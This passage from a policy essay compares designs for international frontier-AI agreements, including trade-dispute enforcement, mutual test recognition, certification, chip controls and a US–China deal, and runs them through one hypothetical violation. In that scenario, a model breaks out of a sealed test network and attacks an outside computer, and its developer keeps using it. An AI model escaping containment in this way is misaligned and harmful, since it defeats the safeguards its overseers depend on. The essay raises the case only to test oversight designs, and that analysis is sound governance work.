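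The two sides settled in 2009. The United States suspended the duties, and the EU agreed to admit 20,000 tons a year of hormone-free beef duty-free, rising to 45,000 tons, according to the US Trade Representative's office (USTR 2009). Farmers in Australia, Uruguay and Argentina then filled much of the quota, so the United States threatened new duties until a 2019 deal gave it a share of its own (USTR 2019).

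This outcome is tolerable for beef, because Europeans kept a rule they wanted and American farmers got something in return. In an AI agreement, it would let a rich home state pay for the right to release dangerous models.

Retaliation can work when the sums are larger. In 2015 arbitrators let Canada and Mexico retaliate against more than $1 billion of American exports a year over a meat-labeling law, and the United States repealed the law before they could start. *US–COOL Retaliation* (2017) notes that this was only the twelfth WTO dispute to reach that stage.

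### Appeals into the void

The WTO's Appellate Body has seven seats, and each appointment needs consensus. The United States blocked new appointments because it thought the body had overstepped its mandate, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear a case. In June 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 130 countries, proposed for the 98th time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again, according to EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods*.

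A country that loses before a WTO panel can now easily avoid complying by appealing to a body that cannot hear the appeal, which leaves the ruling pending. Governments still use the system and had filed 55 new cases by October 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026).

The WTO's founders made it almost impossible for one country to block a ruling, but they let any country block the appointment of judges. Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid blocked appointments by having vacancies filled by lot from an agreed list whenever members can't reach consensus.

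In 2020 a group of WTO members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten hear appeals between participants. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the MPIA reached 62 members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. Its members include the EU and its member states, Britain, China, Japan, Canada, Australia and Brazil. The March 2026 list in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) does not include the United States, India or South Korea.

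Countries outside the MPIA can still arrange an appeal for a single case, as Indonesia did with the EU in 2026 over palm oil. But of the two main home states of frontier developers, China has joined the MPIA and the United States has not, so neither can count on a working appeal against the other. Sumana and Van den Bossche expect the Appellate Body to remain unable to hear appeals for years (*The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, 2025).

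### Why trade disputes are a poor model for AI safety

Even if a case met the 15-month target, several leading models would be superseded before it ended. WTO remedies also don't cover past breaches. If a country let one untested model onto the market and then fixed its testing before the compliance deadline, it would face no penalty, however dangerous the model was.

Lost trade is also the wrong measure of the damage. In the hormones case, an exporter complained that a safety rule was too strict, and it could measure its loss by the beef it hadn't sold, but lenient testing of an AI model may not reduce foreign companies' sales.

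Suppose a badly tested model has a 1% chance of enabling a cyberattack that would cost Kenya $5 billion. The expected harm is $50 million, but if Kenya sells no competing model, it loses no trade. Arbitrators who found an advertising forecast too speculative would be unlikely to accept a claim based on a 1% chance of an attack. Members could instead agree on penalties in advance, perhaps as a share of the developer's foreign sales.

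Retaliation works by persuading a government to withdraw a measure, which doesn't help once a model's weights are public. A complaint about a planned open-weight release is therefore useful only if members can order a pause while experts investigate.

### Faster ways to respond

Country B's quickest response is to suspend recognition of country A's tests unilaterally, much as a safeguard clause lets a regulator ban a certified product. B would then require its own test before a new model could launch there.

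Governments may suspend or end recognition for unrelated reasons. In June 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse because talks on a broader agreement with Switzerland had stalled, not because anything was wrong with the exchanges. Switzerland responded by barring EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares. In 2021 Swiss makers of medical devices lost their easy access to the EU market because of the same dispute.

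Temporary measures can also last a long time. In 2003 the EU made its ban on five of the six beef hormones provisional while it looked for better evidence, and the ban was still in force more than 13 years later. To prevent this, an AI agreement could end a suspension automatically after 30 days unless independent experts confirm the safety concern.

The experts could work quickly if they answered only factual questions, such as whether A's institute had kept complete logs. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a comparable procedure for labour rights that deals with one workplace at a time. Mexico normally gets 45 days to investigate a complaint. If the two governments still disagree, a panel can ask to visit the site and then has about 30 days to decide. Penalties can apply to that workplace's goods instead of the whole country's. In March 2026 a panel found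 a "severe" denial of rights at a Mexican mine, according to USTR (2026).

An AI version could target one developer in the same way. But the labour procedure applies almost entirely to Mexican workplaces, which made it easy for the United States to accept. It would be much less willing to accept a fast procedure aimed mostly at American companies.

Another option is to make penalties return automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participant could complain of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's allies could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later.

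This "snapback" was automatic only after a country triggered it. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, after the United States had left, but the Europeans waited six years to trigger the snapback. Russia and China then refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force.

Members of an AI agreement would have no lifted sanctions to restore, so the agreement would have to withdraw benefits instead. For example, a country's developers could lose recognition of their tests 30 days after a complaint unless the members voted to continue it. The agreement could require an expert finding first, to stop one hostile member from abusing the process.

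The CPTPP, the Pacific trade pact, excludes its chapter on regulatory coherence from dispute settlement, and the EU's agreement with Japan does the same for regulatory cooperation. Regulators can then admit a problem without giving the other side material for a trade case. Testing institutes that compare methods would benefit from the same protection. Extending this protection to a duty to delay dangerous releases would be a mistake, because a government could then ignore the duty and refuse to discuss it.

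### The right to leave

A country that expects to lose a dispute can also leave the agreement. Even if the agreement has no withdrawal clause, a country may still leave under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares the exit terms of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment.

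| Treaty | Terms for leaving | Who has used them |
|---|---|---|
| START (nuclear arms) | "Extraordinary events", six months' notice | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | "Extraordinary events" | United States, 2002 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | "Extraordinary events" | North Korea, 2003; many members don't accept that it left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | "Extraordinary events", three months' notice | Nobody |
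| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months' notice, but no exit during an armed conflict | Nobody |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years' notice, no reason needed | Japan |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | One year's notice, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol (ozone) | One year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody |

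None of these treaties sets a condition, such as the danger passing, that would end the treaty for all members. They mostly deal with a single member that wants to leave early. Few members have done so, though countries can also stop cooperating without formally leaving. In 2023, for example, Russia said it was suspending its participation in New START, a successor to START.

Finke recommends an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on these conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

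The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction so far of a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement started building one, a member could give notice and be free of the cap by the time the data centre was ready. About 72% of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's 2010 sample had longer notice periods. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

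The four-month notice period makes sense for a member that fears being overtaken, but it gives the other members little protection. A country that already has large data centres could spend those months preparing a training run and start the run the day it left. The fixed term has a similar weakness. As Finke acknowledges, developers who expect the cap to end can prepare for that date.

Easy exit does attract members. Suppose a country has an 80% chance of gaining 2 a year from a five-year agreement and a 20% chance of losing 10 a year because an outsider catches up. Without a right to leave, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the country stays out. If it can give a year's notice as soon as the losses begin, the value rises to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and it joins. Shortening the notice to four months adds only about 1.3 more. In this invented example, most of the benefit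 comes from having any right to leave, so negotiators could ask for fairly long notice without losing the member.

The drawback of allowing withdrawal is that a government can leave legally instead of cheating. A required notice period reduces this risk in a testing agreement. A model will probably have lost its lead by the time the period ends, so a government would rarely gain from leaving just to release one model. But a government that thinks it is about to win a decisive race would probably leave anyway, or ignore the notice period.

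A country should not be able to escape a penalty by leaving the agreement, so complaints about earlier breaches should continue after it gives notice. The notice period has to be longer than the dispute procedure, or the country will have left before the experts report. With a 30-day procedure, four months' notice is enough. If disputes took as long as they usually do at the WTO, members would have to give several years' notice, which few home states would accept.

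## Four complete designs applied to one violation

An agreement's rules on testing, penalties and exit have to work together. Following a single violation from start to finish can show whether they do.

Suppose an American developer trains a new model, and in the agreed test the model breaks out of a sealed network and attacks a computer outside it. The agreement bars the developer from using such a model, even internally, until it passes a repeat test. The developer keeps using it to write code and do AI research. The US government knows but declines to act, because it thinks a delay would help China.

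This violation is hard to punish because the developer sells nothing and sends nothing abroad. The example optimistically assumes that the United States has joined the agreement, though it did not sign even the Paris Declaration.

### A pact between allied institutes

In the least demanding design, allied testing institutes accept one another's results as evidence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) says institutes would probably need to do this under any international agreement. Some tests require security clearances and deep access to the model, which an institute may get only for models built in its own country.

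Such a pact would often need no penalties. The British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed before OpenAI released the model, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Enforcement is harder when a developer doesn't fix the problem.

A trade agreement could give the pact a committee and legal force. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, consider a global AI treaty improbable because the United States, the EU and China regulate AI so differently. They propose adding AI rules to trade agreements one at a time. Each agreement would have a standing committee that could update the technical annexes, interpret the rules and run joint audits. Members would also have to tell one another about AI safety incidents that may cross borders, and give each other access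 to the audit logs of high-risk systems.

In the example, the partner institutes would see the failed test, because members share their logs. They might not learn that the developer was still using the model, because the duty to notify covers incidents, and deliberate use of a failed model is not obviously an "incident" until something goes wrong. Even a shared incident register could miss it. Under a proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a register shared by the EU and Britain would handle highly sensitive cases separately, including cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

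Suppose an employee reports the violation to the British institute three weeks after the test, and Britain asks the committee for an audit. If the committee decides by consensus, the United States can block the audit. If the United States can't block it and independent experts take 30 days to establish the facts, they finish about seven weeks after the test, which is roughly as long as a typical frontier model stays in the lead.

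Britain could suspend its recognition of American tests within days, without the committee's approval. This would delay the developer's next product in Britain but would not affect the model it is using at home. Britain could also start a trade dispute, if the agreement allows disputes about its AI chapter. That would probably take over a year, and if the arbitrators counted only lost trade, they might find that Britain had lost none.

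Existing trade agreements offer little to build on. The first stand-alone article on AI appeared in a 2020 agreement between Australia and Singapore. By October 2025 only 2% of trade and digital economy agreements had an explicit AI provision, and most of these provisions only commit members to try. Kushe and Mugdha propose that each promise to try come with a timeline for making it binding, and that the committee oversee the change. This would help, but a government that later regretted its promise could still refuse to make it binding.

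### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries after checking that they have adopted the agreed minimum rules and can reliably enforce them. In one version of the rules, a certified country would license frontier models trained with more than a set amount of computation (for example, 10²⁴ operations), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not provide computing power to unlicensed companies or projects.

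In the design's basic form, each country decides whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. It could ban imports of goods produced with any use of an uncertified country's AI, and stop exporting AI chips to that country. In the strong form, a country must put these restrictions into its own law to be certified.

Each country would rather leave the cost of imposing sanctions to others, a common problem that the strong form is meant to solve. Suppose banning an uncertified country's products costs a small member 3 and brings it a benefit of 1. In the basic form, the member would lose 2 by imposing the ban, so it doesn't. In the strong form, a member that refuses would lose its own certification and its access to the other members' markets. If the largest market is worth 8 to it and eight smaller ones are worth 0.2 each, it would lose 9.6 by refusing, so it imposes the ban. But if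 the country with the largest market leaves, the small member would lose only 1.6 by refusing, so it stops enforcing. Trager and colleagues expect that the departure of a key state could set off a chain of reactions that reduces the strong agreement to the basic one, if it survives at all.

The IAIO might be slow to discover the violation because it would audit the American regulator, not the developer, and its auditors might arrive months later. Trager and colleagues want national regulators to act as a "firewall" because they worry that international inspectors in the leading companies would learn technical secrets and pass them on. The firewall doesn't help when the national regulator is ignoring the violation. Other countries could run their own assessments, as the FAA does in aviation, but they would still need evidence from inside the company.

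The IAIO would then have to decide whether one refusal to enforce the rules shows that the whole American system is unreliable. Its governing board might reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. The United States would therefore probably help choose the body that judged it, and might even join that body. The whole process could take a year or more if it followed the timetables of ICAO and the FATF, two of the models for the design.

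Decertification would be a severe penalty because it would hit every American developer, including those that had followed the rules, who would then have a strong reason to press Washington to act. But other countries would have to give up a huge range of products, because American AI now helps to write so much of the world's software. As with circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, customs officers could not tell which products to stop. Members would probably look for almost any reason not to decertify the United States. The threat would be more believable against a home state with a smaller economy.

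If the United States wanted to protect the developer, it could also try to avoid the rules by taking over the developer's internal project and turning it into a defence project. The design covers only civilian AI and excludes systems that a state builds under its direct authority for the military or intelligence services.

Trager and colleagues have partial answers to the problem of powerful states. Reserved seats give those states a reason to join, and a small group can start without waiting for everyone. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could agree on minimum rules and use trade restrictions to draw in others. They think these restrictions would probably pass the WTO's necessity test if the measures reduce the risks. That is easier to argue for a ban on a dangerous model than for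 a ban on goods, such as furniture, designed with its help.

Their evidence that certification works comes partly from aviation. Accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft and air traffic control must explain much of this. ICAO began its audits only in 1999, so the audits can't explain any earlier improvement.

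### Inspectors, chips and a conditional treaty

Other authors want an international body, or a network of institutes, to check the developers' work directly. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would share the benefits of AI, set standards and check that countries follow them. The agency would develop in phases, starting with the existing testing institutes and later adding remote monitoring and data-centre inspections. Inspections could take a long time to arrange. The IAEA took about 13 years from its founding to settle its model inspection agreement.

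A separate Secure Chips Agreement would provide the penalty. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield argues that this would affect few other buyers, because only about one in 400,000 chips made is this advanced. Members could track most of these chips with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. A stockpile would not help a country for long, because new generations of chips soon make the old ones uncompetitive.

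Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would pause individual models. Testing institutes would set a threshold for training computation and evaluate every model above it during development, with access to the model's inner workings. Development could continue only if the institutes were convinced that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, so the United States could not escape it by relabelling the project as military.

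The threshold would be hard to agree on. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. But the model in the example would probably exceed all of them, and the institutes would know that it had failed. They would have a harder time proving that the developer was still using it. Usage reports from a data centre can reveal a large training run, but the computing staff do with a finished model may look much like any other customer's. Inspectors would need records of which model the chips were running.

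The treaty's weak point is enforcement. Scholefield and colleagues' summary gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but their detailed provisions make states responsible for enforcing a pause. The provisions name no penalty if the institutes order a pause and the US government ignores them. A pause could take effect the same day if a country wants to comply, but it might never take effect otherwise.

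Belfield's chip penalty fills this gap for most countries. The United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia could lose access to the chips it needs for its next model, though developers there could keep using the chips they already have. But the penalty would do little to the United States, because its allies would almost certainly not cut it off. Chips could also have a built-in control that slows or stops them unless an outside party keeps renewing its approval. That could work within hours, but engineers would first have to develop it, and the US government would have to accept it.

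Critics of an IAEA for AI argue that countries don't agree on the danger, that AI is intangible software, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that evaluations will produce evidence about the danger, that training a frontier model takes enormous physical data centres, and that most assessments consider the IAEA successful. The point about data centres is good for training but weaker for internal use, which needs far less computing power. It also assumes that computing power will keep driving progress, and Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. DeepSeek's efficient training suggests this is already happening.

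A more serious worry about the conditional treaty is that tests are too unreliable to justify stopping a company's work. Scholefield and colleagues agree that evaluation is an immature science, so they say institutes should also consider audits and a "safety case", in which the developer presents evidence that the risks are below an agreed limit. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense when a mistake could be catastrophic. It also gives the institutes a lot of power, because a developer can't prove that a model lacks every dangerous ability.

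The two proposals in this group differ on China's role. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would have to include both the United States and China to be effective. Belfield considers an agency of American allies without China more likely. He answers the charge that the chip agreement is hostile by pointing out that, unlike current export controls, it offers a country a way to regain access. This may not reassure Chinese officials. The World Internet Conference group argues that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them.

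### A reciprocal deal between the United States and China

A narrower option is for the two main home states to make a deal about a few dangers that threaten them both. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from a security policy centre in Geneva, lists four shared concerns that such a deal could cover: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that people can't control. Countries would test frontier models for these dangers before release, and companies would report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

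The article doesn't set out a treaty between the two countries or name any penalties, so negotiators would have to add both. They might also drop mass manipulation, since American and Chinese officials would probably disagree about what counts as manipulation. Biological weapons are a better place to start, because neither government would gain from terrorists having them. Cyber tests are easier to check, but both governments want models that are good at hacking.

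The definition of a frontier model would also need work. GCSP suggests a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, combined with abilities well beyond earlier models. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a 10²⁶ threshold would not have covered GPT-5. The abilities requirement would exclude even more models.

A deal that covers only testing before release would also miss the violation in the example. If the deal covered internal use, China would still have to discover the violation, probably through intelligence or a public leak, which could take days or years. Each government would then judge for itself whether the other had broken the deal, so the United States could not veto a Chinese response, but it could deny the accusation and refuse to show any evidence.

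China could respond within days by restricting exports of rare earths. It could also let its own developers use models that had failed their tests. But if each such model had a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given month, using a second one would raise the chance of at least one accident from 2% to about 4%. A better agreement would limit retaliation to trade and end it once the developer that broke the agreement stopped using its model.

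Shared fears may not lead to shared duties, since many of the examples of agreement in the GCSP article come from voluntary frameworks, including some by companies. The article responds that governments usually start with narrow, practical measures and build on them, as they did in aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. Aviation only partly fits this pattern, because 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month in 1944, according to Trager and colleagues. Even so, starting small seems sensible for two rivals whose incident channel was still not working in mid-November 2026.

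### How the designs compare

The table lists the two forms of certification and the two inspection proposals separately because they differ in important ways. The speeds are rough estimates for the example violation.

| Design | Members | Depth | Who might detect the violation | Penalty | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition pact | A few allies | Low; each country keeps its own limits | Partner institutes, if someone tells them | Loss of recognition; possibly tariffs | Days to suspend; over a year for tariffs |
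| Certification, basic form | A core group, then others | Medium; common minimum rules | The home regulator; international auditors later | Trade bans by countries that choose to impose them | A year or more |
| Certification, strong form | The same, but harder to start | High; members must also restrict trade | The same | Trade bans by all members | A year or more, then automatic |
| Inspection agency with chip controls | Mostly American allies | High; inspections and common rules | Inspectors with records of what chips ran | No new advanced chips | Months or years before it hurts |
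| Conditional treaty | Must include the United States and China | Very high; institutes can call for a pause | Institutes and inspectors | A pause, which the home state must enforce | Same day if the state complies |
| US–China deal | Two countries | High, but only for a few risks | Each side's intelligence agencies | Retaliation by the other side | Days after detection |

None of the designs would reliably stop the developer within seven weeks if the United States refused to help. The bilateral deal comes closest, because China can impose a penalty without anyone's permission, but it has the weakest way of establishing what happened. The other designs would work better against smaller home states. Canada, for example, could not veto an inspection as easily, and losing trade or chips would hurt it much more than it would hurt its partners.

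### If an outsider publishes the weights

If the developer is instead in a country that never joined the agreement, and it publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model, detection is no longer a problem. Any institute can download the model and test it within days. But nobody can recall the copies, so the main question is whether the agreement could have prevented the release.

A recognition pact has no power over outsiders, but its members could still divide up the tests, share the results, and warn hospitals and power companies about the attacks the model makes possible. In this case, these steps may be more useful than a penalty.

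Under jurisdictional certification, the developer's country would be uncertified from the start. Businesses in countries that enforced the import ban could not buy that country's products if they used the model, which would reduce the commercial reward for publishing it. Criminals would ignore the ban. The restrictions might have persuaded the country to join earlier, especially if it also needed chips from members.

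Chip controls could have prevented the release by stopping the developer from training the model. They might work against a newcomer with no other source of chips, but would be less effective against China, which has its own.

The conditional treaty and the bilateral deal have an advantage here, because China would belong to both. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, so the most likely source of this problem would already be inside the agreement. An outsider in a third country would probably be further behind the frontier, which would give defenders more time. Washington and Beijing could also jointly pressure its government. They have some reason to do so, because a dangerous model that anyone can download would undermine the protocol that, according to GCSP, Scott Bessent said in May 2026 they would establish to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

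### Combining the designs

Several of the designs could build on one another. Belfield's first two phases are tests by national institutes and closer cooperation among them, which is roughly what a recognition pact would provide. An IAIO could use the same institutes' results and audits when deciding whether to certify a country. Trager and colleagues see no conflict between a global minimum and stricter rules within a smaller club. Belfield describes certifying countries and inspecting projects as two ends of a spectrum, so an organisation could begin by auditing regulators and inspect a few data centres later.

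Some parts conflict with each other. Kushe and Mugdha want trade agreements to guarantee predictable, non-discriminatory access to computing power and advance notice of most chip controls. A country that had made those promises would find it harder to cut off chips as a penalty. If chip controls applied regardless of what China did, the United States would also have less to offer in a bilateral deal.

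A reasonable sequence would start with a pact between a few allies, such as Britain and Canada, that includes a duty to report the internal use of any model that fails an agreed test. The United States and China could negotiate separately on biological weapons and cyberattacks without waiting for the allies to finish their pact. Once several institutes had passed audits and proficiency tests, the allies could turn their pact into the basic form of certification and admit other countries.

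They should wait to adopt the strong form, with automatic trade restrictions, until enough medium-sized economies have joined to sustain the restrictions without the United States. In the earlier example, enforcement collapsed when the largest market left because the remaining markets were too small to matter. If each had been worth 0.5 instead of 0.2, the small member would still have lost 4 by refusing to enforce, and the ban would have held.

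A conditional treaty would have to come last, because institutes would need widely trusted tests before governments let the institutes decide when to pause a model. Parts of it could start much earlier. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could already require security audits of AI developers, and require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report on those customers' use of computing power.
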